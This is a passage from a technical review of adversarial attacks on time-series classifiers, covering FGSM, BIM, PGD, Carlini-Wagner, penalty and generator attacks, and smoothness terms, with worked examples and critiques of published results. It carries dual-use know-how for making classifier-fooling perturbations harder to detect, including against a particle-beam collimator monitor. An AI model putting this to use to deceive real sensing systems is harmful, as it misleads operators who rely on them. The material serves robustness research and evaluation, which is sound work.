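The rescaled perturbation is the allowed perturbation nearest to r. Any s in the ball has ‖s‖₂ ≤ ε, so by the triangle inequality its distance from r is at least ‖r‖₂ − ‖s‖₂ ≥ ‖r‖₂ − ε. The rescaled perturbation is exactly ‖r‖₂ − ε from r.

The perturbation r = (−0.05, 0.20, −0.02, 0.01) has an L2 norm of 0.207. With an L∞ budget of 0.10, clipping gives (−0.05, 0.10, −0.02, 0.01). Only the second point changes, from four times the size of the first to twice its size. With an L2 budget of 0.10, rescaling multiplies every point by 0.48, which gives (−0.024, 0.096, −0.010, 0.005) and preserves the points' relative sizes.

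The L2 step also follows a different direction, the gradient divided by its length, which is the best direction for the linearised loss under L2. Sensitive points therefore move more than insensitive ones. On the four-point series, three L2 steps of 0.08 reach a length of 0.24, and projection onto a ball of radius 0.20 shortens the perturbation to (−0.085, 0.171, −0.043, −0.043). The score falls by 0.47 to −0.07. The L∞ perturbation of 0.10 at every point also has an L2 norm of 0.20, but lowers the score by only 0.40. However, the L2 attack moves one point by 0.171, which exceeds an L∞ budget of 0.10.

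### Where the sawtooth comes from

In the worked example, the BIM perturbation is −0.10, +0.10, −0.10, −0.10, which plots as a sharp spike followed by a flat stretch. Both shapes also appear on real series. Where the gradient keeps its sign for many time steps, the perturbation stays flat at the limit. Where the sign alternates, neighbouring points move in opposite directions and the gap between them changes by up to 2ε. With ε = 0.1, the gap can change by 0.2. On a smooth spectrograph whose neighbouring values differ by 0.01, that is twenty times the natural difference.

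Pialla and colleagues attribute these shapes to clipping and note that a sawtooth is easy to spot on a smooth series. Their own comparison suggests that clipping is not the only cause. They plotted one series from the Beef dataset, which contains spectrograms of pure and adulterated meat, under several attacks. A gradient method of their own, which penalises the L2 norm and does no clipping, also produced sawtooth patterns. Clipping its perturbation afterwards made the noise less conspicuous, though still visible.

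The jaggedness more likely begins in the gradient, which can change sign from one time step to the next because training doesn't require it to be smooth. The sign function then makes all these changes the same size, repeated steps push the points out to the limits, and clipping flattens the peaks. If so, removing the clipping won't make the perturbation smooth, and an attack needs a penalty on jumps between neighbouring points, one of the remedies in the section on smoothness.

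Lowering ε makes the sawtooth jumps in the perturbation smaller, but Pialla and colleagues point out that it also lowers the attack success rate. They conclude that BIM cannot be both hard to detect and highly successful. That conclusion depends on the data, because a jump of 0.2 may be no larger than the jumps already in a noisy series.

### What a budget of 0.1 allows

On a z-normalised series, ε = 0.1 keeps every point of the perturbed series within a tenth of a standard deviation of the original. If the original ranges from −2 to 2, the band of allowed values at each time step is 5% of that range. The constraint doesn't limit how the perturbation changes over time, so the perturbed series may follow the top edge of the band throughout or jump between the edges at every time step.

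When every point is shifted by ±ε, the perturbation has the largest L2 norm that the budget permits, ε√T. For a Beef spectrogram, which has 470 points, that norm is 2.17 when ε = 0.1. An L2 budget of the same size does not keep each point within ±ε. An attacker with that budget could copy the L∞ attack, but could also move a single point by more than two standard deviations and leave the other 469 unchanged.

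The budget's effect on the classifier is harder to predict from ε. FGSM raises the linearised loss by ε Σₜ |gₜ|. This sum has one term per time step, but the terms may shrink as the series gets longer, so experiments are needed to tell whether shorter series are more resistant. The ResNet in the 2019 experiments, for example, averages its features over time before it classifies, so doubling the length may roughly halve the influence of each point and leave the sum about the same.

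### The 2019 results on 85 datasets

With ε = 0.1, Ismail Fawaz and colleagues report that FGSM reduced the ResNet's accuracy by 43.2% on average and BIM by 56.89%.

The 43.2% reduction is in percentage points, as shown by the accuracies that Ismail Fawaz and colleagues published with their code. On Beef, for instance, FGSM took accuracy from 76.7% to 20.0%, which the paper reports as a reduction of 56.7%. Averaged over the 85 datasets, accuracy was 83.2% before the attack, 40.0% after FGSM and 27.3% after BIM. The drops are 43.3 and 55.9 points, or 52% and 67% of the original accuracy. The FGSM drop matches the paper's figure apart from rounding, but the BIM drop is one point lower than the published 56.89, which is probably a misprint for 55.89.

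The results behind these averages vary widely by dataset. On OSULeaf, BIM lowered accuracy from 97.9% to zero. On wafer, a set of sensor readings from chip manufacturing, FGSM lowered accuracy only from 99.8% to 86.6%, while BIM lowered it to 7.3%. Testing with FGSM alone would have made that network look fairly robust. BIM's extra steps don't always help, however. On four datasets of finger-bone outlines, FGSM lowered accuracy by 1 to 3 points more than BIM did.

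BIM's advantage also shrank when Ismail Fawaz and colleagues tested the perturbed series on a second network, a fully convolutional one trained on the same data. Its accuracy fell by 38.2 points under FGSM and 42.8 under BIM, a gap of less than 5 points, compared with nearly 13 on the ResNet. BIM's later steps probably exploit details specific to the attacked network.

Leaving aside DiatomSizeReduction, where accuracy was already very low, the datasets on which BIM achieved least were these:

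| Dataset | Points per series | Accuracy before | After FGSM | After BIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two_Patterns | 128 | 100.0% | 98.2% | 96.7% |
| ItalyPowerDemand | 24 | 95.9% | 92.5% | 91.6% |
| synthetic_control | 60 | 100.0% | 94.3% | 94.0% |
| SonyAIBORobotSurfaceII | 65 | 98.6% | 89.2% | 88.7% |
| FaceAll | 131 | 85.5% | 76.7% | 72.5% |
| CBF | 128 | 98.9% | 86.1% | 84.8% |

Ismail Fawaz and colleagues offer two explanations for why small perturbations sometimes fail to change the predicted class. The first is that Two_Patterns, synthetic_control and CBF are simulated datasets whose classes were designed to look different, so a change too small to see may also be too small to turn one class into another. The second is the length of the series. For one ItalyPowerDemand series that they examined closely, neither attack worked until ε reached 0.3.

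The published accuracies only partly support the length explanation. The four datasets with the shortest series, from 24 to 70 points, all kept more than 82% accuracy under BIM. But accuracy fell to between 8% and 21% on the archive's ten finger-bone datasets, which have 80 points per series, and from 100% to 0.4% on TwoLeadECG, which has 82. Going from 70 points to 80 raises the maximum L2 norm of the perturbation by only 7%, which can't explain such large drops in accuracy.

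The distance between classes is a more likely explanation. The finger-bone outlines are smooth curves that differ subtly, so 0.1 may be large compared with the differences between classes, and an attacked outline may no longer belong to its true class. Kroll reached a similar view from later experiments, in which accuracy hardly fell on datasets with clearly distinct classes but fell far more on those with narrow decision boundaries.

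### Results from 2025

Kroll repeated FGSM, BIM and PGD at the same budget on all 128 datasets of the 2018 archive, attacking the self-supervised models Series2Vec, TS2Vec and TS-TCC. These models learn to summarise a series as a list of features without class labels. A separate classifier, here a support vector machine, then learns the classes from those features. The table compares the average accuracies with those from 2019.

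| Model | Datasets | No attack | FGSM | BIM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet (Ismail Fawaz and colleagues) | 85 | 83.2% | 40.0% | 27.3% | not run |
| Series2Vec (Kroll) | 128 | 72.4% | 64.3% | 56.5% | 51.9% |
| TS2Vec (Kroll) | 128 | 76.7% | 71.0% | 70.9% | 71.1% |
| TS-TCC (Kroll) | 128 | 68.6% | 60.7% | 63.2% | 55.0% |

FGSM lowered the ResNet's score by 43 points and these models' scores by 6 to 8. This difference may not mean that self-supervised models are much harder to fool, though Kroll does credit TS2Vec's training method with its robustness.

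Judging by accuracy, the attacks grow stronger from FGSM through BIM to PGD only on Series2Vec, though Kroll writes that they do so on all three models. On TS2Vec, accuracies under the three attacks are within half a point of one another, so dozens of steps would have gained little, if anything, over one. On TS-TCC, BIM did less damage than FGSM, and PGD did much more than either. In the pseudo-code, PGD differs from BIM only in its random start, so the 8-point gap between them suggests that gradients at the original series are a poor guide for attacking this model.

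A transfer experiment gives more direct evidence. Kroll trained substitute models on a separate slice of the data, computed PGD perturbations against them and applied these to the original models. An attack that uses the original model's gradients should do at least as well as one that uses a substitute's. Yet perturbations from a substitute TS-TCC lowered accuracy by 14.1 points on TS-TCC and 6.1 on TS2Vec, while the direct attacks lowered it by 13.5 and 5.5. Kroll reads the TS-TCC result as a hint of obfuscated gradients, where a model looks robust because its gradients don't lead the attack to effective perturbations. The differences are small and each combination ran only once, so they prove little. But they do mean that the accuracies in the table are upper limits, and that a stronger attack with the same budget might lower them considerably.

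Results on individual datasets follow the same pattern as in 2019. ItalyPowerDemand is still hard to attack. Under PGD, TS2Vec kept its 95% accuracy and TS-TCC fell from 93% to 86%. On ChlorineConcentration, whose classes lie close together, PGD lowered Series2Vec's accuracy from 74% to about 26% and TS2Vec's from 75% to 43%, even though TS2Vec's average loss across datasets was under 6 points.

### Choosing epsilon

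Most of these experiments set epsilon to 0.1 because earlier ones did. Ismail Fawaz and colleagues chose the value "heuristically", following two papers on images. Pialla and colleagues kept it, as did Kroll. Pixel values usually run from 0 to 1, so 0.1 is a tenth of the full range for an image, but it is only a fortieth for a z-normalised series that runs from −2 to 2. Using the same epsilon makes results easier to compare, but it gives no reason to think that a change of 0.1 is invisible on any particular series.

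*ReLATE+* defends ε = 0.1 as a balance between effectiveness and subtlety, but its own detection results make the subtlety doubtful. On six multivariate datasets, a detector based on wavelets, which pick out brief local disturbances, recognised 44.0% of FGSM attacks at ε = 0.01, 92.7% at 0.1 and 99.3% at 0.2. (The text gives the lowest budget as 0.001, but the results table gives 0.01.) Detection of AutoPGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, rose similarly, from 42.7% at 0.01 to 90.3% at 0.1.

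Running the attack at several budgets shows much of what a single budget leaves out, and it also tests the attack itself. Almost any classifier should fail when the budget is large enough, so if accuracy stays high as ε grows, the attack is probably weak. By this test, the FordA curves suggest that BIM is a stronger attack than FGSM.

A sweep still doesn't show which budget matters in practice. Fink and colleagues took theirs from the sensors. Their collimator classifier labels each window of the two-channel monitor signal "channeling" (the crystal is well aligned), "partial well" (a weaker and undesirable alignment) or "no channeling". The signal varies for two reasons. Each monitor has its own electronic noise, and fluctuations in the beam affect both monitors together. A single ε for every value would ignore the second fact, so they built the perturbation from two parts:

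change at time t in channel c = σ_c (0.10 uₜ + 0.02 vₜ,c)

Here σ_c is the channel's standard deviation in that window, uₜ is a disturbance common to both channels, and vₜ,c is a disturbance specific to each channel. PGD searches over u and v and clips both to [−1, 1], so every result stays within the noise model. No value can move by more than 0.12 standard deviations. After analysing the noise in ordinary monitor readings, Fink and colleagues chose 0.10 and 0.02 as a conservative upper bound on plausible fluctuations.

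They then halved and doubled the budget. PGD failed on 87.2% of the test windows at half the budget, 79.4% at the measured level, and 39.2% at double. The classifier is thus reasonably stable at the noise they expect but unstable at twice that level. This matters to an operator, and a result at an arbitrary budget of 0.1 could not have shown it.

The structure of the noise mattered as well as its size. When Fink and colleagues let each channel vary independently by up to 0.12, PGD failed on only 66.9% of windows. The limit on any single value was the same, but the attacker could now push the two channels in opposite directions. The results also depended on the software. With identical PGD settings, two standard toolkits gave 79.4% and 83.8%, a difference of 13 windows.

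A budget based on noise requires choosing a cutoff, because electronic noise is roughly normally distributed and a normal distribution has no maximum. If the cutoff is three standard deviations of the noise, an L∞ attack that pushes every point to the edge has a typical size three times that of real noise, and a simple check on the variance of the residual signal might expose it. Scaling by σ_c has a different problem, because a tall peak in the window increases σ_c and therefore the permitted change, even if the electronic noise in the monitor is no greater than before.

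The collimator study also shows that a per-window budget does not enforce consistency across windows. The classifier examines a sliding window as the crystal rotates, so successive windows share nearly all their readings. An operator follows the trend in the classifications and might dismiss a single false classification as a glitch. Fink and colleagues therefore optimised one perturbation of a whole scan against 16 consecutive windows, keeping each altered reading the same in every window that contained it. The predicted class changed smoothly from "channeling" to "partial well" across the targeted stretch, and they judged the rest of the trace visually unchanged. They demonstrated this on one scan, chosen because it contained all three classes, so the result does not show how often such an attack would work.

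## Penalising the size of the perturbation

Clipping requires the attacker to choose a budget before the attack starts. The weighted form drops the budget and adds a penalty on the perturbation's size to the attack's objective. Szegedy and colleagues attacked images this way in 2013, with cross-entropy as the other term. Most time-series versions follow Carlini and Wagner, who replaced the cross-entropy. Their attack succeeded on every image they tried, even against defensive distillation, a training method that had cut the success rate of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%.

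### The logit margin

For a target class t, Carlini and Wagner minimise

‖r‖₂² + c · f(x + r)

where f compares the target's logit with its strongest rival:

f(x′) = max(largest logit among the other classes − zₜ, −κ)

When κ = 0, the attack ends close to the decision boundary. In the coffee example, the logits are 2.0 for Robusta and 1.0 for Arabica, the target, so f is 1.0. After the perturbation moves the logits to 1.4 and 1.6, the difference is −0.2 and f is 0. Beyond the boundary f stays at 0, so only the distance term still affects r, and it pulls the series back towards the original.

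A positive κ makes the attack continue until the target class leads by κ. In the four-point linear classifier, where the score serves as the margin, setting κ = 0.10 means the attack must lower the score by 0.50 instead of 0.40, which lengthens the shortest perturbation from 0.171 to 0.213. The extra confidence helps when the perturbed input must also fool a second network. Carlini and Wagner used it to transfer attacks from an ordinary network to a distilled one.

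They chose this f after comparing seven candidates on images of handwritten digits. Two of the seven measure the same margin, one in logits and the other in softmax probabilities. With randomly chosen targets, the logit version always succeeded, while the probability version succeeded 44% of the time because softmax is nearly flat far from the decision boundary. If the correct class leads the target by 12 logits in a two-class problem, the target's probability is about 0.000006, and a small rise in its logit barely changes that. The same rise at the boundary has about 40,000 times the effect, so a constant large enough to start the attack is far too large near the boundary. For one of the probability-based terms, the constants averaged about a million. Logits change almost linearly between an image and its adversarial counterpart, so a single constant can work along the whole path.

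### What the constant does

The four-point classifier shows how c determines where the attack stops. When a perturbation has length d, lengthening it slightly raises the squared L2 penalty at a rate of 2d per unit. In the best direction, the score falls by 2.345 per unit, so the score multiplied by c falls by 2.345c. These rates are equal at d = 1.17c, and the attack stops there unless it reaches the boundary first.

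The boundary is at a distance of 0.171, so the attack stops short of it when c is below about 0.145. Above that value, the best perturbation does not depend on c.

Gradient descent takes very different routes to it, however, depending on c. With a step size of 0.1 and c = 0.15, the attack approaches the boundary slowly and crosses it on the sixteenth step, at a length of 0.171. With c = 10, the first step alone has a length of 2.35, almost 14 times the minimum. The distance term then takes eleven steps to shrink the perturbation to 0.201. Soon afterwards the series returns to class A, and the next step overshoots again. Overshooting a linear boundary only wastes time, because the boundary is just as easy to find again. But a neural network's boundary is curved, and such a large jump may lead to a more distant crossing.

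Papers on time series often write the penalty as ‖r‖₂, without the square. Pialla and colleagues use this form, and so does *Fre-CW* (2025), which adapts the attack to forecasting. Each unit of length then adds the same amount to the penalty, however long the perturbation already is. On a linear classifier, the attack therefore either leaves the series unchanged or takes it to the boundary. In the example, the switch happens at c = 0.426. A series with a score of 0.80 would need twice the constant under the squared penalty but the same 0.426 under the unsquared one. A value of c that works with one formula may therefore fail with the other.

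### Searching for the constant

Carlini and Wagner look for the smallest c that produces the target class, using a modified binary search. A plain binary search on the four-point series, starting between 0 and 1, would go like this:

| Trial | c | Final score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | on the boundary | lower c |
| 2 | 0.250 | on the boundary | lower c |
| 3 | 0.125 | 0.06 | raise c |
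| 4 | 0.188 | on the boundary | lower c |
| 5 | 0.156 | on the boundary | lower c |
| 6 | 0.141 | 0.01 | raise c |

After six trials, the answer lies between 0.141 and 0.156. (The table counts reaching the boundary as success. A real attack has to go slightly past it.)

Each trial is a complete optimisation. In comparing the seven terms, Carlini and Wagner ran 20 trials of 10,000 gradient steps each, or 200,000 steps per image. Much of that was a safety margin, because in 92% of cases the optimiser came within 5% of its final result in the first 1,000 steps. In 70% of cases, the smallest successful constant gave a distance within 5% of the best they found with any constant, and in 98% it was within 30%. Their attack also restarts from random points near the original, since gradient descent can settle on a crossing of the decision boundary that is not the nearest.

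### From pixels to measurements

A time-series attack can optimise r directly because it has no pixel range to respect. The image attack must also round every pixel to one of 256 levels. Carlini and Wagner's changes are small enough for this rounding to matter, so where necessary they repair the result by adjusting one pixel at a time. The numbers in a time-series file need no such rounding, but many sensors record in steps. Suppose an electricity meter records to the nearest 10 watts and a household's readings have a standard deviation of 500 watts. One step is then 0.02 on the normalised scale, and rounding removes any change below 0.01. A BIM perturbation with most points at ±0.1 would remain almost intact. An L2 attack would lose some of the many small changes it makes at points where the classifier is less sensitive.

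The attack also needs a target class. To compare it with untargeted attacks, Pialla and colleagues set the target to the class with the second-highest probability. That class is often the easiest to reach, but another class's boundary may be nearer. Suppose the second class's score is 1 below the top score and the gap closes by 2 per unit of perturbation size, while the third class's score is 2 below and its gap closes by 10. Under a linear approximation, the second class is 0.5 away and the third is 0.2 away. Trying every class and keeping the closest result avoids the problem, but takes one attack per class.

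### A penalty compared with a hard limit

The table shows the results of applying both methods to three series with the linear classifier's weights. Clipping uses ε = 0.15, and the penalty attack searches for c.

| Starting score | Score after clipping | L2 size, clipping | L2 size, penalty | Largest change, penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | −0.50 | 0.30 | 0.043 | 0.036 |
| 0.40 | −0.20 | 0.30 | 0.171 | 0.145 |
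| 1.20 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.512 | 0.436 |

Clipping makes a change of the same size to every series. That change is seven times larger than necessary on the first series and too small to reach the boundary on the third. The penalty attack reaches the boundary on all three with the smallest possible L2 change, but it moves one point in the third series by 0.436, almost three times the clipping limit. An attacker who must keep every reading within a known noise level therefore needs clipping. The penalty is better for measuring how close each series is to the boundary.

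With c held fixed, a penalty does impose a loose limit. Leaving the series alone costs c · f(x), and the best perturbation cannot cost more than that, so

‖r‖₂² ≤ c · f(x)

If c is 1 and the correct logit leads by 10, the perturbation's length can be at most 3.16. On a coffee curve of 286 points, this is a root-mean-square change of 0.19 per point, nearly twice the usual clipping budget. The limit is different for every series. Searching for c removes the limit, because the search raises c until the attack succeeds.

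An experimenter can impose a budget afterwards by counting every perturbation that exceeds it as a failure, but the budget has to use the same norm as the penalty. With an L∞ budget of 0.12, the penalty attack on the middle series would count as a failure because its largest change is 0.145, even though clipping at 0.12 would have changed the class.

### The Gradient Method

Pialla and colleagues designed a penalty attack of their own for time series, the Gradient Method (GM). It minimises

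−μ · KL(p, q) + α‖r‖₂

where p and q are the classifier's probabilities before and after the perturbation. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another:

KL(p, q) = Σₖ pₖ log(pₖ / qₖ)

For the coffee curve, the change from (0.73, 0.27) to (0.45, 0.55) gives a divergence of 0.16. Because of the minus sign, the attack increases this divergence.

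GM needs only the classifier's original output, not the true class or a target. But KL rewards any change in the probabilities, including greater confidence in the original class. For example, going from (0.60, 0.40) to (0.90, 0.10) gives a divergence of 0.31, almost twice that of the coffee attack, without changing the predicted class. This is mainly a risk for series on which the classifier is already unsure.

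The KL term also behaves differently from the logit margin, both at the start of the attack and after the series crosses the boundary. KL is at its minimum when r = 0, so its gradient there is zero and an attack that started from the original series would not move. Pialla and colleagues start from a random r. Once the series has crossed the boundary, KL keeps rising as the original class's probability falls towards zero, whereas Carlini and Wagner's f stays at 0. GM can therefore push the series well past the boundary before the length penalty stops it, so its result is generally not the smallest perturbation that works.

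Only the ratio of α to μ affects the result, and Pialla and colleagues set both to 1. They tested other values of α on the Beef and Car datasets, using a version of the attack with an added smoothness term. On both datasets, a smaller α fooled the classifier on more series, as one would expect when larger changes are penalised less. With the same α, a given change per point is penalised more heavily on a longer series.

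They also ran GM with clipping at ε = 0.1, which restores the hard limit. Clipping only after the attack has finished can undo it. If an attacker cuts the largest value of the finished penalty perturbation for the four-point series from 0.145 to 0.10, the score rises from 0 to 0.09 and the series returns to class A. Clipping at each iteration, as BIM does, lets the other points compensate.

### The comparison on 128 datasets

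Pialla and colleagues attacked InceptionTime, a deep convolutional classifier, on the test series of all 128 UCR datasets. They rank GM as the most successful attack, followed by BIM, the smoothed version of GM, and the Carlini-Wagner attack. The paper gives no average success rates, but it plots the smoothed version against each of the other attacks, dataset by dataset. The direct comparison of GM with BIM is in the code repository.

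In those plots, GM had a higher success rate than its smoothed version on almost every dataset. The smoothed version's success rate was about the same as BIM's and slightly higher than Carlini-Wagner's, and its perturbations were smaller than BIM's on most datasets. Their L2 norm stayed below 2.5 on every dataset, while many of the Carlini-Wagner norms were larger. However, on the single Beef series shown in detail, Carlini-Wagner made the smallest change and the smoothed version made the largest.

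Carlini-Wagner probably came last more because the constant was fixed at 1, without a search, than because of the method. A constant too small for some series and too large for others would explain both the lower success rate and the larger norms. *Fre-CW* describes the same attack as typically stronger and more stable than attacks that follow the gradient's sign, which also suggests that the benchmark tested a weak configuration.

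The comparison between GM and BIM doesn't hold perturbation size equal either. BIM could move each point by at most 0.1, while unclipped GM had no such limit. GM's higher success rate may be due to the larger changes it could make to the difficult series.

### Networks trained to output the perturbation

These penalty attacks solve a new optimisation problem for every series. An adversarial transformation network does most of the work in advance. It is a second neural network, g, that takes a series and returns an altered one, and the penalty is part of the loss that trains it. Karim and colleagues took the design from Baluja and Fischer's work on images. Their loss is

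β · distance(g(x), x) + distance(probabilities for g(x), desired probabilities)

To set the desired probabilities, the program takes the classifier's original output, replaces the target class's probability with 1.5 times the largest one, and rescales the list to sum to 1. For the coffee curve, (0.73, 0.27) becomes (0.73, 1.095) and then (0.40, 0.60). The target class becomes the most probable by a modest margin, and the other classes keep their original order. Reaching these probabilities should require less distortion than reaching full confidence in the target.

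Karim and colleagues also give g the gradient of the target class's probability with respect to the input. So their attack still needs one gradient for each new series, taken from the classifier or from the student network that imitates it.

The weight β has the same role as α in GM, but one β applies to the whole training set. The network can reduce its average loss by making large changes to a few difficult series, with no limit on the change to any one series. Karim and colleagues tried five values of β, from 0.1 to 0.00001. The smallest makes the penalty almost negligible. If the distances are sums of squares, moving 100 points by one standard deviation each adds only 0.001 to the loss, while reaching the desired coffee probabilities reduces it by 0.22.

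They trained on 42 UCR datasets of sensor, heart, eye-movement and blood-pressure recordings, using half of each test set. The results are the number of series that the classifier got right before the perturbation and wrong after it. This table shows the results for a fully convolutional network on four datasets. The typical change per point is the square root of the published mean squared error.

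| Dataset | White-box successes | Typical change | Black-box successes | Typical change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarLightCurves | 899 | 0.04 | 577 | 0.25 |
| FordA | 796 | 0.30 | 103 | 0.34 |
| TwoLeadECG | 368 | 0.54 | 318 | 0.33 |
| Wafer | 2,805 | 0.65 | 543 | 0.36 |

Clipping at 0.1 would keep the typical change at or below 0.1, but the white-box attack's typical change exceeded 0.1 on all but a few of the 42 datasets. Karim and colleagues call the black-box perturbations of this network "indiscernible", which is hard to reconcile with typical changes of 0.25 to 0.36.

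The counts also depend on the target class, which was the same for all of them. On the Trace dataset, the white-box attack fooled the convolutional network once with that target and 37 times with another. The generators also produced adversarial examples on the unused half of the test sets without further training, again most often in the white-box attack on the convolutional network.

Harford, Karim and Darabi (2020), in *Adversarial Attacks on Multivariate Time Series*, applied the same loss to 18 multivariate datasets. Their success rates are uncertain because the reported counts don't fit the described split of each test set into halves. On ArticularyWordRecognition, the white-box attack succeeded on 223 series, although half the test set is only 150. Dividing by all 300 gives a cautious estimate of 74%. The typical change was 0.32. The black-box attack, which has access only to predicted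 classes, succeeded on four series, with a typical change of about 0.01. On CharacterTrajectories, the white-box attack succeeded on 706 of the 1,436 test series and the black-box attack on 9, again with much smaller changes.

### GENADA

*GENADA*, from August 2026, also trains a generator but puts a hard limit in place of the penalty. The perturbation during training is

r = ε · tanh(G(x))

where tanh keeps every change within ε. The loss is the classifier's cross-entropy for the opposite label, which restricts the method to two-class problems. Training needs gradients through the classifier, but the finished attack needs only one pass through the generator. An iterative version, iGENADA, applies the generator several times with smaller steps and clips the result.

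The experiments use three datasets: PowerCons (180 training series), GunPoint (50) and Strawberry (613). The classifiers are an LSTM (a recurrent network), PatchTST (a transformer) and ResCNN (a convolutional network). This table gives the share of test series whose predicted class changed, with the best generator design in each case. The iterative FGSM column shows results for BIM with ten steps.

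| Dataset and classifier | FGSM | Iterative FGSM | GENADA | iGENADA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PowerCons, LSTM | 36.1% | 11.3% | 18.5% | 67.4% |
| PowerCons, PatchTST | 38.2% | 67.4% | 66.1% | 57.2% |
| PowerCons, ResCNN | 38.2% | 88.7% | 45.6% | 74.4% |
| GunPoint, LSTM | 53.3% | 82.0% | 71.3% | 77.3% |
| GunPoint, PatchTST | 87.6% | 96.9% | 77.3% | 90.7% |
| GunPoint, ResCNN | 6.4% | 98.9% | 87.3% | 77.3% |
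| Strawberry, LSTM | 82.4% | 87.3% | 78.9% | 75.7% |
| Strawberry, PatchTST | 62.9% | 89.3% | 95.1% | 90.0% |
| Strawberry, ResCNN | 22.7% | 96.9% | 97.3% | 53.0% |

Iterative FGSM was the strongest attack in six of the nine cases, with an average of 80%, against 71% for GENADA and 74% for iGENADA. The comparison also somewhat favours the generators, because it uses the best of several generator designs. The generators are faster, however, since they don't compute gradients for each new series.

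These rates are for budgets (ε) of 0.3 to 0.4, three to four times the usual 0.1. The one-pass attack changes every point by exactly ε, so at ε = 0.3 the perturbation's L2 norm is 3.6 on a 144-point PowerCons series and 4.6 on a 235-point Strawberry series. The typical change per point is similar to many of those Karim and colleagues obtained with a penalty.

*GENADA* uses a size penalty only in a "distilled" variant, for an attacker who can run iterative FGSM once on the training data but has no access to gradients afterwards. A generator learns to copy the stored perturbations by minimising

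‖r − r_teacher‖₂² + α‖r‖₂²

If the generator could copy the teacher's perturbation perfectly, the solution would be r_teacher / (1 + α). The penalty therefore shrinks the perturbation by the same factor at every point, whether or not the classifier is sensitive there. With α = 0.25, a change of 0.30 becomes 0.24. Carlini and Wagner's penalty works together with the classifier's output, so it concentrates the change where it has the most effect.

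According to the paper, a generator that copies its teacher perfectly cannot fool the classifier more often than the teacher does. An imperfect copy can, as generators built on S4, a sequence model, did on two of the three Strawberry classifiers. On GunPoint, which has 50 training series, the best generators kept most of the teacher's success rate, while the weaker ones lost much of it.

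## Controlling the smoothness and frequency of the perturbation

Norms such as L2 and L∞ ignore the order of the changes in time, so a smooth perturbation and a jagged one can have the same norm. Several groups have therefore added terms or filters that make the perturbation smooth. In *Towards Imperceptible Adversarial Attacks for Time Series Classification with Local Perturbations*, Gu, Zhong and colleagues (2025) instead remove the slow components, because they think those are the ones people notice.

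### Equal size, different shapes

The table compares five perturbations of an eight-point series, all with an L2 norm of 0.283. A neighbour difference is rₜ₊₁ − rₜ. A second difference is rₜ₋₁ − 2rₜ + rₜ₊₁, which measures how sharply the slope changes at a point.

| Perturbation | Largest change | Sum of absolute neighbour differences | Sum of squared second differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant, 0.1 at every point | 0.100 | 0 | 0 |
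| Ramp, rising evenly from −0.153 to 0.153 | 0.153 | 0.306 | 0 |
| Step, four points at −0.1 and four at 0.1 | 0.100 | 0.200 | 0.08 |
| Spike, 0.283 at the fourth point only | 0.283 | 0.566 | 0.48 |
| Alternating, plus and minus 0.1 | 0.100 | 1.400 | 0.96 |

Both measures are zero for the constant perturbation and highest for the alternating one. The step is smoother than the ramp by absolute differences, even though it has a sudden jump, but the ramp is smoother by second differences. A lower score on either measure does not necessarily make a perturbation harder to see, since a single spike in a quiet stretch may be noticed sooner than a fine ripple.

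Requiring smoothness can also force the attacker to use a larger perturbation. The four-point linear classifier has weights of 1, −2, 0.5 and 0.5, which sum to zero, so a constant offset doesn't change its score. A straight ramp can change the class, but it has to run from 1.2 down to −1.2. Its L2 norm is 1.79, over ten times the minimum of 0.171. The same happens in a neural network when the gradient changes sign from one time step to the next, because a smooth perturbation then raises the loss at one point and lowers it at the neighbouring one.

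### The Smooth Gradient Method

Pialla and colleagues built the Smooth Gradient Method (SGM) by adding a smoothness term to their Gradient Method. It minimises

−μ · KL(p, q) + α‖r‖₂ + λ Σₜ |rₜ₊₁ − rₜ|

The last term is a fused lasso, a penalty statisticians use to make neighbouring values equal. The attack is the original Gradient Method when λ = 0. All three weights are 1 in the main experiments.

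Terms with equal weights can have very different effects on the attack. On a 470-point Beef spectrogram, a sawtooth of ±0.1 has an L2 norm of 2.17, but its smoothness penalty, the sum of absolute differences between neighbouring points, is 93.8. A single slow wave of the same height has an L2 norm of 1.53 and a smoothness penalty of only 0.4. To offset its penalties, the sawtooth would have to lower the original class's log-probability by roughly 96, so λ = 1 nearly rules out sawtooths.

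The fused lasso allows jumps, however, because it penalizes the total rise and fall. A rise of 0.2 adds the same penalty whether it happens in one time step or over fifty. In statistics, the penalty is popular because it produces flat stretches separated by jumps. An attacker who wants to avoid jumps would do better to penalize the squared differences between consecutive time steps. One jump of 0.2 then adds 0.04 to the penalty, while fifty rises of 0.004 add 0.0008 in total.

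To score the results, Pialla and colleagues borrowed a penalty from spline drawing software:

s(x) = 1/(T − 1) · Σₜ (xₜ₋₁ − 2xₜ + xₜ₊₁)²

A straight line scores zero. A sine wave's score rises with its height and its number of periods. For slow waves, doubling the height multiplies the score by 4 and doubling the number of periods multiplies it by about 16, so frequency affects the score more than height does.

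Pialla and colleagues also state a theorem that a lower score means a smoother series, defining "smoother" as a smaller limit on how fast the slope can change. The spike and the alternating perturbation are a counterexample, because the spike has the lower sum of squares (0.48 against 0.96) but the larger maximum change of slope (0.566 against 0.4). Their proof shows that a limit on slope changes puts an upper bound on the score, but the limit can't be inferred from the score. The score is still a reasonable average, but it can miss one conspicuous kink in a long series.

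Across the UCR archive, SGM had the best average rank for smoothness, followed by the clipped Gradient Method, Carlini-Wagner, the unclipped Gradient Method and BIM. Ranks don't show how large the differences were. The order also partly reflects how smoothness was measured, because only SGM penalised differences between neighbouring points, and the smoothness score is calculated from changes in those differences.

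On both datasets where they varied λ, Beef and Car, the attack fooled the classifier on fewer series as λ rose. They recommend tuning λ for each dataset. They also found SGM particularly weak on datasets with smooth series or clearly distinct classes. The weakness on smooth series is a problem for the attacker, because a sawtooth perturbation would be most conspicuous there and a smooth one most useful.

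### The variance of neighbour differences

Chen and colleagues replaced the L2 norm in the Carlini-Wagner attack with a different measure:

d_smooth(r) = variance of the neighbour differences rₜ₊₁ − rₜ

If every difference is the same, the variance is zero. For the eight-point examples, it is 0.039 for the alternating perturbation, 0.023 for the spike and 0.005 for the step.

A constant offset adds nothing to the smoothness penalty because the differences between its successive values are all zero. This is appropriate, since the offset preserves the shape of the ECG. But z-normalisation removes the offset when it subtracts the mean, so Chen and colleagues kept the altered ECG at mean 0 and variance 1.

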